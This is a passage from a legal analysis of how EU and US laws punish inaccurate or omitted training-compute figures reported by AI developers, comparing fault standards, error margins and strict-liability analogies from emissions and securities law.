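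Under these rules, the Commission may never receive the estimates that matter most, which are those just below the threshold. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute but has nothing to notify. If the developer in the running example estimates 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the mistaken figure stays in its own files unless the Commission requests the technical documentation. According to the Commission, some developers of open-source models below the threshold do not have to maintain that documentation for the authorities. A rule could address this by setting a lower threshold for reporting than for the other duties, for instance 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The regulator would then receive estimates that fall just short of the higher threshold, and a developer could be liable for an inaccurate figure as well as for failing to notify.

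A reporting rule also has to specify the form of the number. The Commission wants a single estimate with two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25. Rounding causes little error, but it can make a total just above the 10^25 threshold appear not to exceed it, as when 1.04 × 10^25 becomes 1.0 × 10^25.

A range would show the uncertainty better than a single number. If the developer in the running example reported 8.1 × 10^24 to 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP, a regulator could see that the model might have crossed the threshold. But a developer can make a range almost impossible to falsify by widening it. The rule would have to specify how confident the developer must be that the true value lies inside the range, and which end of the range determines whether the duties apply. Under the Commission's approach, the developer reports a single number in the notification and sets out the uncertainties in its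 documentation.

### What a 30 per cent margin permits

The Commission lets developers use any estimation method if they judge the result to be accurate within 30 per cent. It allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training is complete. A rule with such a margin has to specify whether the percentage is of the true value or the reported one. In the running example, an estimate of 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP is too low by 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 25 per cent of the true value but 33 per cent of the reported one.

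The European Commission defined the margin as 30 per cent "of the reported estimate". The table calculates the margin on that basis for three assumed utilisation rates, when actual utilisation was 40 per cent.

| Assumed utilisation | Reported figure (true figure: 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP) | Error as a share of the true figure | Error as a share of the report | Within the Commission's margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
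| 30 per cent | 8.1 × 10^24 | 25 per cent | 33 per cent | No |
| 33 per cent | 8.9 × 10^24 | 18 per cent | 21 per cent | Yes |
| 50 per cent | 1.35 × 10^25 | 25 per cent | 20 per cent | Yes |

The first and last estimates miss the true figure by the same amount, but only the understatement falls outside the margin. The Commission calculates the 30 per cent margin from the reported value, so if T is the true value and R the report, T must lie between 0.7R and 1.3R. R can then be as low as T ÷ 1.3, which is 23 per cent below the true value, or as high as T ÷ 0.7, which is 43 per cent above it. If the margin were 30 per cent of the true value, a report could be 30 per cent off in either direction. The Commission's rule is stricter on understatements, which are the more harmful error near a threshold, though nothing in the guidelines suggests that this was the aim.

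An estimate within the margin can still fall on the wrong side of the threshold, as 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP does here. This can happen to any model whose true compute is between 10^25 and just under 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold still applies to the compute actually used, so a developer may have made an acceptable estimate and still have the duties that apply to models with systemic risk. The guidelines do not explain whether an acceptable estimate would excuse the developer for not having notified the Commission.

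The margin also depends on the developer's opinion, because an estimate has to be accurate within 30 per cent "in the providers' best judgement". Read literally, this wording can allow an estimate that is 40 per cent off if the developer believed it was within the margin, and can rule out one that is 10 per cent off if the developer had no confidence in it. A court might decide that "best judgement" requires a competent effort. Either way, the regulator cannot establish a breach only by comparing the report with the true figure. A legislature that wanted strict liability would have to remove the reference to best judgement, so that the margin limits the actual error.

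The rule could also allow a larger error in forecasts than in reports on completed runs. A limit of thirty per cent is easier to justify for a forecast, because once the run is complete the developer has its logs and can check the total by both methods of calculation.

### Accurate figures that mislead

DeepSeek reported that the direct development of its V3 model cost less than $6 million. Casper and colleagues object that this figure excluded the cost of training R1, a more powerful model that DeepSeek distilled to improve V3. DeepSeek had not published that cost. Casper and colleagues do not dispute the $6 million itself, but even if DeepSeek had added up every item correctly, anyone who took the figure as the cost of building such a model from scratch would have been badly mistaken.

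The rule determines whether a compute report on the same basis would be wrong. Under the Commission's guidelines, DeepSeek could properly leave out R1's training because R1 was a teacher model. Casper and colleagues would include it. A law that punished only false figures would not cover a report that gave a correct number for a narrow set of activities. To cover it, the law would also have to punish misleading omissions or specify exactly what the number must include.

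Casper and colleagues propose itemised reports as a remedy. If a developer lists the compute for pre-training, synthetic data, teacher models and abandoned runs separately, and gives its reasons for excluding any of them, a regulator that disagrees about one item can recalculate the total. Itemising also makes liability fairer. When a developer explains why it left out the teacher model, the regulator can see how it interpreted the rule. If the developer gives only a total, the regulator can't tell whether it interpreted the rule that way or hid something. The European Commission asks for part of this information. A notification should describe how the developer made its estimate and what approximations it used.

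A separate cost figure can expose some errors. Casper and colleagues give the example of a developer that pays another company to run a model. The developer may not know how many operations it bought, but the invoice shows what it paid. The separate thresholds they propose are also meant to catch projects that are cheap but computationally intensive, or the reverse. Senate Bill 1047 had thresholds for both cost and compute, but it covered a newly trained model only if the model exceeded both, so a developer could avoid coverage by staying below either one.

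### Records, signatures and corrections

A rule should specify which underlying records a developer must keep, such as chip-hours, measured utilisation, token counts and the formula applied, because nobody can check a total later if the developer kept only the total. A regulator also needs these records to tell what a figure measures and how it was produced, since labels alone are unreliable. *SLDBench v2* (2026), a collection of data from many training experiments, includes one dataset with a column called "cost_flops" that actually contains the number of parameters in each model. In another, the training compute column was calculated with the formula based on parameters and tokens, which is a legitimate method, but the column could not then be used to check that formula independently.

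The rule should also specify who answers for the report. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the developer or its authorised representative submits the notification. The Commission's list of what the notification should cover includes the compute estimate and the method, but not a certificate from a named executive. Such a certificate matters most where liability depends on knowledge. An engineer may know that the total leaves out some synthetic data, while the lawyer who submits it does not. If an executive has to sign the report and confirm having asked the responsible engineers, the company will find it harder to keep what the engineers know from the person who answers for the report.

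Definitions change, so a report should state which version it follows. The Commission warns that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves, and it can also adjust the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had called for an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Without a stated version, a figure that was correct when the developer filed it could look like a misstatement a year later.

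Finally, the rule has to specify what a developer must do when it finds an error. The European Commission expressly requires a developer to submit a new notification if the Commission accepted its argument that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and it later becomes known that this decision depended on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Its guidelines do not set out a similar procedure for correcting the compute figure in an ordinary notification.

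The developer in the running example would have a particular reason to hesitate before correcting its figure, because the correction could reveal a missed deadline. Its model crossed 10^25 FLOP on day 29 of training. Suppose it discovers three months later that its utilisation was 40 per cent and not 33. Notification is due within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that it will. On a literal reading, the deadline passed on day 43, when the developer still believed its original estimate. A rule that gave developers a fixed period after discovering an error, and stated how a prompt correction affects the penalty, would make it easier to report errors.

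## What current laws require and which errors they punish

Of the EU and American laws now in force, only the EU's AI Act requires developers to report their training compute to a regulator. California uses training compute to decide which developers its law covers but does not require them to report it, and laws in New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027. In those states, a developer that miscalculates its compute may fail to meet its legal duties without making any false statement.

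A law can require different levels of fault for a false statement and a neglected duty. The AI Act requires at least negligence for a fine in either case. The three states excuse false statements that were honest and reasonable, but they have no such exception for failing to publish a required document. If a developer calculated its compute carefully but got a slightly low figure, and so didn't publish a required document, it could avoid a fine under the AI Act and still face a penalty in California.

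### The EU's AI Act

Article 52 requires a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP to submit a notification with the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. Annex XI requires developers to record in their technical documentation the computational resources they used for training, such as the number of floating-point operations. This duty also applies to models below the threshold, except for some open-source models. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If a lawyer replies on the developer's behalf, the developer remains fully responsible for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

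Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer if it finds that the developer "intentionally or negligently" infringed the relevant provisions, ignored a request for information, supplied incorrect information, refused access to a model, or failed to take a measure the Commission requested. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

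Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so the Commission has to establish fault. This is an ordinary negligence standard, which is stricter than intent-based liability but more lenient than presumptive liability. Before it decides, the Commission must tell the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

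The Act does not define negligence. The Court of Justice has required the same kind of fault for fines under EU data protection law, and its 2023 *Deutsche Wohnen* judgment suggests how it might interpret Article 101. The Court held that a company can be at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it knew. The company's managers need not have known about the conduct. If the Court took the same view of the AI Act, a developer could not avoid a fine by showing that its executives never saw the calculation.

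Negligence can be hard to establish. The developer in the running example, whose model used 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, assumed 33 per cent utilisation instead of measuring it, calculated 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP and notified nobody. If the Commission later requested its documentation and found the mistake, it could argue that a company about to spend millions on a training run knows that it should measure utilisation. The developer could reply that its estimate was within the Commission's own 30 per cent margin. That is a good defence to a charge of negligently supplying a wrong figure, but a weaker one to a charge of negligently failing to notify, because the developer also had the parameter and token counts, and multiplying them would have given a figure above the threshold.

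Article 101 is less clear about a wrong number in a notification that the developer submitted without being asked. It mentions incorrect information in the same point as ignoring a request under Article 91, so a court could decide that the point covers only replies to requests. The Commission would then have to show that the notification infringed Article 52 itself. A developer that reported 4 × 10^25 FLOP when it had used 3 × 10^25 would have a reasonable defence, since its notification correctly showed that the model was above the threshold. The Commission could avoid this problem by requesting the figure under Article 91.

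The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### California's threshold

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. When they release a new model, they must publish a short transparency report with items such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, provides the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

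A frontier developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report. None of these documents has to state the model's training compute. The framework requirement fits the general direction of American lawmaking. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on regulation that has developers adopt and publish safety frameworks.

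SB 53 defines its compute threshold less specifically than the European Commission's guidelines do. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The statute does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or recomputation, and it has no error margin. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 2 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data cannot tell from the statute whether it has crossed the threshold of 10^26.

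The statute is clearer about plans. It covers a person who has used, "or intends to use", enough compute to exceed the threshold, so a developer can have duties as soon as it starts a run it plans to take past 10^26. The same wording probably protects a company that lightly fine-tunes another developer's frontier model, because the company itself has used only a small part of the finished model's total compute, which includes the original run.

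Lawmakers seem to have expected problems with the definition. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to it each year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how early and how easily a developer can tell whether it is covered, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

A developer that used ten times the compute of the running example, 1.08 × 10^26 operations, and made the same mistake about utilisation would calculate 8.9 × 10^25 and conclude that SB 53 does not apply. If it were a large developer with no other frontier model, it would publish neither a framework nor a transparency report with the required summaries. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a large developer that "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document", and the provision does not require intention or negligence. The cap is $1 million per violation, so the two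 missing documents could cost the developer up to $2 million.

This looks like strict liability, although a court could still read a fault requirement into the provision. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so a court could be lenient about an honest mistake. But SB 53 gives this developer no defence of reasonable care, however good its records are.

### California's ban on false statements

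SB 53 treats false statements more leniently. It forbids every frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented and followed their framework. However, the ban exempts any statement that was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances".

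A statement must meet both conditions to qualify for the exception. A developer that lied fails the first, and one that honestly believed a number it had never properly checked may fail the second. The exception is therefore close to the test of reasonable care, and the ban can cover careless errors as well as lies. The legislature added the exception late, and a California State Assembly analysis lists it among the changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

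The statute does not specify who has to prove that a statement was honest and reasonable. In civil cases, California courts generally expect a party that relies on an exception to prove the facts behind it. If they follow that approach here, the developer will have the burden, and the ban will work like presumptive liability. The developer could argue that the legislature would have written this burden into the exception if it had intended it, since another part of SB 53, which protects employees who report dangers, expressly requires a developer accused of retaliation to prove its defence by "clear and convincing evidence". No court appears to have decided who has the burden. The question would matter most if a developer had lost the logs from which it calculated a figure.

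SB 53's ban on false statements about risk applies to every frontier developer, but its civil penalty applies only to large ones. A start-up with $100 million in revenue could train a model with more than 10^26 operations, make a false statement about the model's risks and owe no civil penalty under the Act. The start-up might still be liable under other laws, because the Act preserves the duties and remedies they impose.

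### Whether the ban reaches a compute figure

Suppose the developer that used 1.08 × 10^26 operations publishes its figure of 8.9 × 10^25 in a model card, a document that describes a model for its users. The ban still applies to the developer, because its status depends on the compute it actually used. But the ban covers the figure only if it is a statement about catastrophic risk, the management of that risk, or the developer's framework.

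SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The number of operations used to train a model is not, by itself, a statement about any of these things.

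The Attorney General could reply that the legislature used training compute to identify potentially dangerous models, so an understated figure gives readers a false impression of the risk. SB 53 partly supports this argument, since it requires courts to interpret the Act liberally to achieve its purposes, and its findings mention a need for "timely and accurate information". But the argument depends on a broad reading of the word "about". Training compute is only loosely related to danger, so a misleading figure need not mislead anyone about the chance of a catastrophe. If the legislature had wanted to ban false compute figures, it could have required the transparency report to include training compute and banned false statements in it.

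The case is stronger when the developer uses the figure to explain a decision about safety. For example, it might write that its model needed no assessment for catastrophic risk because it used only 8.9 × 10^25 operations. This statement describes how the company manages catastrophic risk, and it is misleading if the true figure would have required an assessment. The statement must also be materially false, meaning roughly that the error is important. An error is probably material if it changes whether a model gets an assessment, but reporting 4 × 10^26 as 3 × 10^26 probably isn't, unless something else depends on the difference.

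A developer's framework can create such a dependence. SB 53 lets large developers choose their own thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer promises to repeat its tests for dangerous abilities whenever training compute reaches twice that of the last model it tested. Its engineers leave a late stage of training out of the count, and the developer reports that it has kept the promise when the new model has passed the limit. That would be a false statement about compliance with the framework. The developer would also have failed to follow its framework, a separate violation that the good-faith exception does not cover.

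The ban probably does not apply to a standalone compute figure that a developer publishes, even if the developer knows the figure is false. It can apply to the same figure when the developer relies on it in describing its safety work.

### New York and Illinois

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) prohibited developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the Act, according to a summary in the National Law Review. Lawmakers then negotiated an amendment with the governor, who signed it on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Wiley.

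The amendment replaced that rule with California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches SB 53 almost word for word in its ban on false statements, its exception for good faith and its threshold of 10^26 operations. The new ban can also reach careless statements, but it covers fewer subjects. The original ban would have covered a false compute figure that a manager knowingly put in a document the original Act required. Under the amended Act, the state would first have to show that the figure relates to catastrophic risk or the developer's framework.

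New York's amended RAISE Act defines a large developer by annual revenue above $500 million instead of by training compute, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A developer still needs to know whether its model crossed 10^26 operations, but an error in that figure can no longer put it in the wrong size category. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level. A first violation can now cost up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. Only large developers face these penalties. As in California, the penalty for failing to publish a required document does not depend on fault.

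New York, unlike California, requires a registration statement. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed one with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement must include the developer's identity, addresses, owners and contact persons, and any other information the office requires. The office can also create new reporting duties by regulation if they would help safety and transparency. It could therefore make developers report their training compute without a new statute.

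A wrong figure in the registration statement would fall under a stricter rule than a wrong figure in a model card. After notice and a hearing, the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a developer "fails to correct false information". The provision does not mention intention or negligence, and the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith does not apply. A developer has to renew its statement at least every two years, so a false figure left uncorrected for two years could cost it $730,000.

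It is unclear when the daily penalty starts. It could start on the day the developer files the false statement, which would make the developer strictly liable. But a developer can hardly correct an error it doesn't know about, so a court might decide that the penalty starts only when the developer learns of the error or the office points it out. In that case, a careful developer that corrected the figure at once would owe nothing for an honest mistake.

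Illinois enacted a third version in July 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), with the same threshold, ban and exception. Its definition of a frontier developer leaves out the words about a developer that "intends to use" enough compute, so it is less certain when a developer with an unfinished training run comes under the Act. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

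Illinois also requires large developers to file a registration statement and renew it every year, and the state's emergency management agency can decide what the statement must contain. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed version of the bill, printed before the governor signed the Act, sets the same penalty as New York, $1,000 a day for uncorrected false information.

The main new requirement in Illinois's law is an independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with the provisions on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. It may not have a financial interest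 in the developer, and its fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days.

An auditor may need compute figures to do its job, although the Act does not tell it to recalculate training compute. A developer's framework has to apply to all its frontier models, and the auditor cannot confirm this without knowing which models exceeded 10^26 operations. If the developer has treated a model trained with 1.08 × 10^26 operations as below the threshold, a thorough auditor could find the mistake. An audit that checked the calculation and found no problem would also help a developer show later that its statement was reasonable.

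The audit duty applies only to large frontier developers. A company that wrongly believes none of its models has crossed the compute threshold will not hire an auditor, so an audit is least likely where the error has the largest legal effect.

### Federal law in the United States

The United States has no federal rule in force that requires developers to report training compute. Executive Order 14110, now revoked, came closest by requiring companies to tell the government about their training of powerful models, their security measures and their safety test results. Until the Commerce Department set other criteria, this duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mostly biological sequences. The order required a specific compute figure only from owners of very large computing clusters, who had to report each cluster's total computing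 power, meaning its speed rather than the amount of computation used to train a particular model.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made this reporting quarterly. Companies planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations within the next six months would have had to notify the Bureau and answer its questions within 30 days. The Bureau never finalized the rule.

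Both the order and the proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry and punishes those who wilfully refuse to provide it. A separate federal statute makes it a crime to give the government false information, but only if a person does so knowingly and wilfully. Under these laws, a developer that carelessly reported a wrong number would have been unlikely to be punished.

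The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026, would set a national standard. In September, the bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Developers would publish transparency reports much like those in California, again without stating training compute.

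The bill would prohibit a developer from "knowingly" making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression in its transparency report, but only about subjects the report must cover. A compute figure that a developer added voluntarily would probably be outside the ban, unless it gave a false impression of one of those subjects, such as the results of a risk assessment. "Knowingly" is also narrower than intent-based liability, which includes recklessness. A manager who files a report despite an engineer's serious warning, but without being sure that the figure is wrong, might not be liable.

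The bill also contains an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The exception adds little, because someone who knows that a statement is inaccurate can seldom make it in good faith, though it might protect a developer that deliberately rounded a number or simplified an explanation.

Like the state laws, the bill treats neglected duties differently. Any frontier developer that violated the transparency section would owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. The bill does not make this penalty depend on fault, so a developer that honestly concluded its model was below the threshold and published no transparency report for 90 days could owe up to $90 million. A large developer that submitted false information in its registration would owe $10,000 a day, and the bill does not mention fault there either. The registration covers identity,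 addresses, owners and contacts. Unlike the New York and Illinois laws, the bill does not let the regulator require additional information of its choice.

The bill would also override much of the state legislation. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which explains the bill for its supporters, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. If Congress passed the bill, a federal ban on knowing false statements would probably replace the states' ban on unreasonable ones. States could still enforce their generally applicable laws.

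The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, currently has the broadest federal power over wrong compute figures. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or knew the claim was false, so an honest mistake can count as deceptive.

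The FTC's power covers what a company tells its customers, so it could apply to a compute figure on a public website but would not apply to a confidential report that only a regulator sees. Most people who use a chatbot will not care how many operations its training took, so the FTC might struggle to show that the number affected them. But a business that plans to modify a model may rely on the figure when it applies the European Commission's one-third rule, so an error may well be material to that customer. A wrong figure given to investors would raise questions of securities law.

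Proof of fault matters more when the FTC seeks money. A first finding of deception ordinarily leads to an order to stop rather than a fine. If the company violates the order, it can owe more than $50,000 per violation. To obtain compensation for consumers after a finding of deception, the FTC must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A developer that published a wrong number in good faith would therefore probably have to correct it, but would be unlikely to pay.

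### How the laws compare

As of October 2026, no regulator appears to have brought an enforcement action over a training compute figure. The European Commission's power to fine developers was then only two months old, the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect, and California does not require developers to report the figure. Courts have therefore not yet decided how any of the AI-specific standards in the table apply to an error in training compute.

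| Law | Is the compute figure reported? | Fault needed to punish a false statement | Fault needed to punish a neglected duty | Who proves fault or care | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, in notifications and in documentation on request | Intention or negligence | Intention or negligence | The Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
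| California SB 53 | No, it only decides coverage | Lack of good faith or reasonableness | None stated | Not specified, but probably the developer | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No, but the regulator could require it | As in California; none stated for registration | None stated | Not specified | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for registration |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | No, but the regulator could require it | As in California; none stated for registration | None stated | Not specified | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for registration |
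| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | No, it only decides coverage | Knowledge; none stated for registration | None stated | The government | $1 million per violation per day; $10,000 a day for registration |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | No, it applies to public claims | None | Does not apply | Nobody, for an order to stop | None for a first violation; over $50,000 for each violation of an order |

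## The case for strict liability

The developer in the running example assumed 33 per cent utilisation and reported 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.08 × 10^25. Under strict liability with no error margin, it would be liable if the regulator proved the true total, and the fact that OpenAI once made the same assumption would not be a defence.

Some scholars defend strict liability for the harm that AI models cause. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan prefers negligence but cites Renee Henson's argument for applying strict liability to catastrophic harm. The case for applying it to compute figures draws on laws covering carbon emissions, water pollution, cars and the sale of shares, under which companies also measure and report their own conduct.

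### Who can prevent an error

The developer holds the logs, employs the people who understand them and decides how much to spend on getting the figure right. It can measure utilisation instead of assuming it, or have a second person calculate the total by a different method. Suppose a second check costs $50,000 and cuts the chance of a wrong figure from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. Under strict liability, with a $1 million fine for every error, the check saves the developer an average of $80,000 in fines, which is more than it costs. Under a negligence rule, the developer has reason to buy the check only if it expects a court to demand it, and a court would have little basis for doing so because the industry has no standard method for measuring training compute. The argument for strict liability depends on regulators finding errors. If they find only half, the average saving drops to $40,000,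 which is less than the check costs.

A developer that cannot measure its compute well can still protect itself by reporting a cautiously high figure. In the running example, assuming 50 per cent utilisation would have given 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would have notified the European Commission. A developer that reports this way might sometimes pay for evaluations it was not required to do, but the cost would fall on the company whose records were poor.

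A developer can avoid a penalty for a wrong compute figure by measuring better, without training or releasing less. This weakens a common objection to strict liability, that it discourages useful activity. Ramakrishnan favours negligence for AI harms partly because it takes better account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others. A developer that had to pay for all the harm its models caused might release fewer useful ones.

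### What it costs to prove fault

To prove negligence, a regulator has to reconstruct a calculation months after the event from the developer's records and its staff's memories. American courts have considered a similar problem under the Clean Water Act, which requires companies that hold permits to discharge waste into rivers to test the waste themselves and report the results. In a 1987 case against Union Oil, a federal appeals court refused to let a company escape liability by attacking the accuracy of its own reports. The court feared that allowing this would add countless hours of litigation and reward "sloppy laboratory practices". The Supreme Court later vacated the decision on other grounds, but companies still find it hard to disown a report. Gardner calls it "nearly impossible" in *Links in the Chain*, a law firm's commentary on a later case.

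Fault is especially hard to prove when a company makes several choices that each look defensible and all favour it. In 2012 the US Environmental Protection Agency measured how quickly some Hyundai and Kia cars slowed down when coasting, and found more resistance than the companies had stated in their applications for certification. Laboratories use the resistance figure to set up emissions tests, so understating it makes a car seem cleaner and more economical than it is. The US Department of Justice reported in *United States Reaches Settlement with Hyundai And Kia in a Historic Greenhouse Gas Enforcement Case* that the companies had overstated fuel economy by one to six miles per gallon.

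According to EPA's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014), the companies had tested within a temperature range that suited their cars, prepared the tyres for good results, and chosen favourable results instead of averages. In some cases they relied mainly on tests with a tailwind. But the alleged violation was the sale of 1,181,776 cars that did not match their certificates, and the government could make that claim without showing what anyone at the companies had intended. Hyundai and Kia agreed to pay $100 million, or about $85 a car, and to spend roughly $50 million on better testing. They also gave up emission credits worth an estimated $200 million or more, which put them where accurate figures would have.

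The Hyundai and Kia case is weak evidence for punishing honest mistakes, because the companies' mistakes may not have been honest. DW's *Fuel economy fraud* (2014) says the companies cherry-picked data. In AFP's *Hyundai, Kia to pay $100 million over fuel economy suit* (2014), the head of Hyundai's American business said it had acted transparently and cooperated fully. The companies settled, so no court decided between these accounts. A supporter of strict liability would answer that no court needed to, because strict liability doesn't depend on intent. A developer reporting its compute could likewise choose 33 per cent from a published range of 30 to 50, and a regulator might spend years trying to find out why.

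A rule that requires knowledge or recklessness can also reward ignorance. A developer that never measures its utilisation does not know that 33 per cent is wrong, but once an engineer measures it and gets 40, the company can no longer safely file the lower figure. Strict liability removes the advantage of not measuring, but so does any rule that requires reasonable care, because a careful developer would have measured. Strict liability has narrower advantages over presumptive liability, which are that it avoids arguments about what reasonable care required and encourages precautions that a court would not have thought to demand.

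### Companies that sell shares

American securities law comes closest to strict liability for a false statement itself. A company that offers shares to the public must first file a registration statement describing its business. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one it needed to include. The law firm Simpson Thacher notes that the company's liability can be "virtually absolute", even for an innocent misstatement.

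The U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* lets directors, underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) and experts such as accountants escape liability for their own part in the statement, usually by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe it. The company has no such defence. A compute law could similarly hold the developer strictly liable but allow the executive who signs the report a defence of reasonable investigation.

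However, one justification for Section 11 does not apply to a compute law. Under Section 11, the company has sold shares to people who relied on its statement, and the damages return some of their money. A developer that files a wrong compute figure has received no money from the regulator to return. The error may have saved the developer the cost of evaluations, but only if it changed the developer's duties.

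### Strict duties and measured figures

The EU's emissions trading scheme imposes a fixed penalty for surrendering too few allowances, whatever the cause. Operators of industrial plants must surrender one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted in the previous year. An operator that surrenders too few by the deadline owes €100 for each tonne not covered, and must still surrender the missing allowances.

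Two Swedish companies missed the 2007 deadline for surrendering emissions allowances, although they had enough in their accounts. They blamed an internal administrative breakdown. Sweden fined them €433,120 and €1,697,320. In *Billerud Karlsborg AB and Billerud Skärblacka AB v Naturvårdsverket* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that they could not avoid the penalty and that national courts could not reduce it. The only exception was force majeure, an event outside the company's control that made compliance impossible despite all due care. The Court reasoned that the emissions trading scheme depended on accurate accounting and that a fixed penalty discouraged manipulation. It also noted that companies had four months to prepare and that governments could send them reminders.

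The Swedish case concerned the transitional rate, but the Court of Justice of the European Union later accepted the full €100 penalty in *Bitter* (2015). According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, the Court allowed the legislature broad discretion. These decisions show that EU law permits a strict, fixed penalty, but not that such a penalty is wise. To adopt one for inaccurate compute figures, EU lawmakers would have to amend the AI Act, which now requires intention or negligence for a fine.

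The Swedish companies had failed to carry out a simple task, whereas Nordzucker, a German sugar producer, had reported the wrong number. Its report for 2005 gave 40,288 tonnes and left out 2,673 tonnes emitted by drying sugar beet pulp, about 6 per cent of the true total. An independent verifier approved the report, and the company surrendered allowances for every tonne in it. The German authority found the problem after the deadline. Nordzucker corrected its report and surrendered the missing allowances, but the authority still fined it €106,920.

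The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v Nordzucker AG* (2015), held that the fixed penalty did not apply, because the law allowed a company to rely on a verified report and a company acting in good faith could not predict what a later inspection would find. National authorities could still punish an incorrect report under their own rules, but they had to consider the company's conduct and whether it acted in good faith or fraudulently. The German court that referred the case had raised the fairness objection that meeting a deadline is simple, but avoiding errors in a report is considerably harder, even when a verifier has checked it.

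Applied to compute, *Billerud* supports strict liability for failing to file a notification on time. *Nordzucker* counts against strict liability for errors in the reported figure, at least once an outsider has verified it. A supporter of strict liability could accept this limit and excuse developers for errors in any figure that an independent verifier had approved, unless the developer had deceived the verifier. The regulator would usually need only the verifier's certificate, so the rule would remain easy to apply. But the exception would help few developers at first, because independent checks of training compute are still rare.

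American water law draws a similar line. In *United States v. Allegheny Ludlum Corp.* (2004), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit confirmed that a company is strictly liable for discharging more than its permit allows. The court thought it "by no means obvious" that the same standard covered faulty reporting, but it made clear that an understated report does not excuse the discharge. A polluter should not be able to exceed its limit and then plead, "laboratory error kept me from knowing that I was in violation!" By the same reasoning, the developer in the running example would be liable for failing to notify the Commission, whether or not the law also punished it for the wrong number.

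### Error margins and estimates

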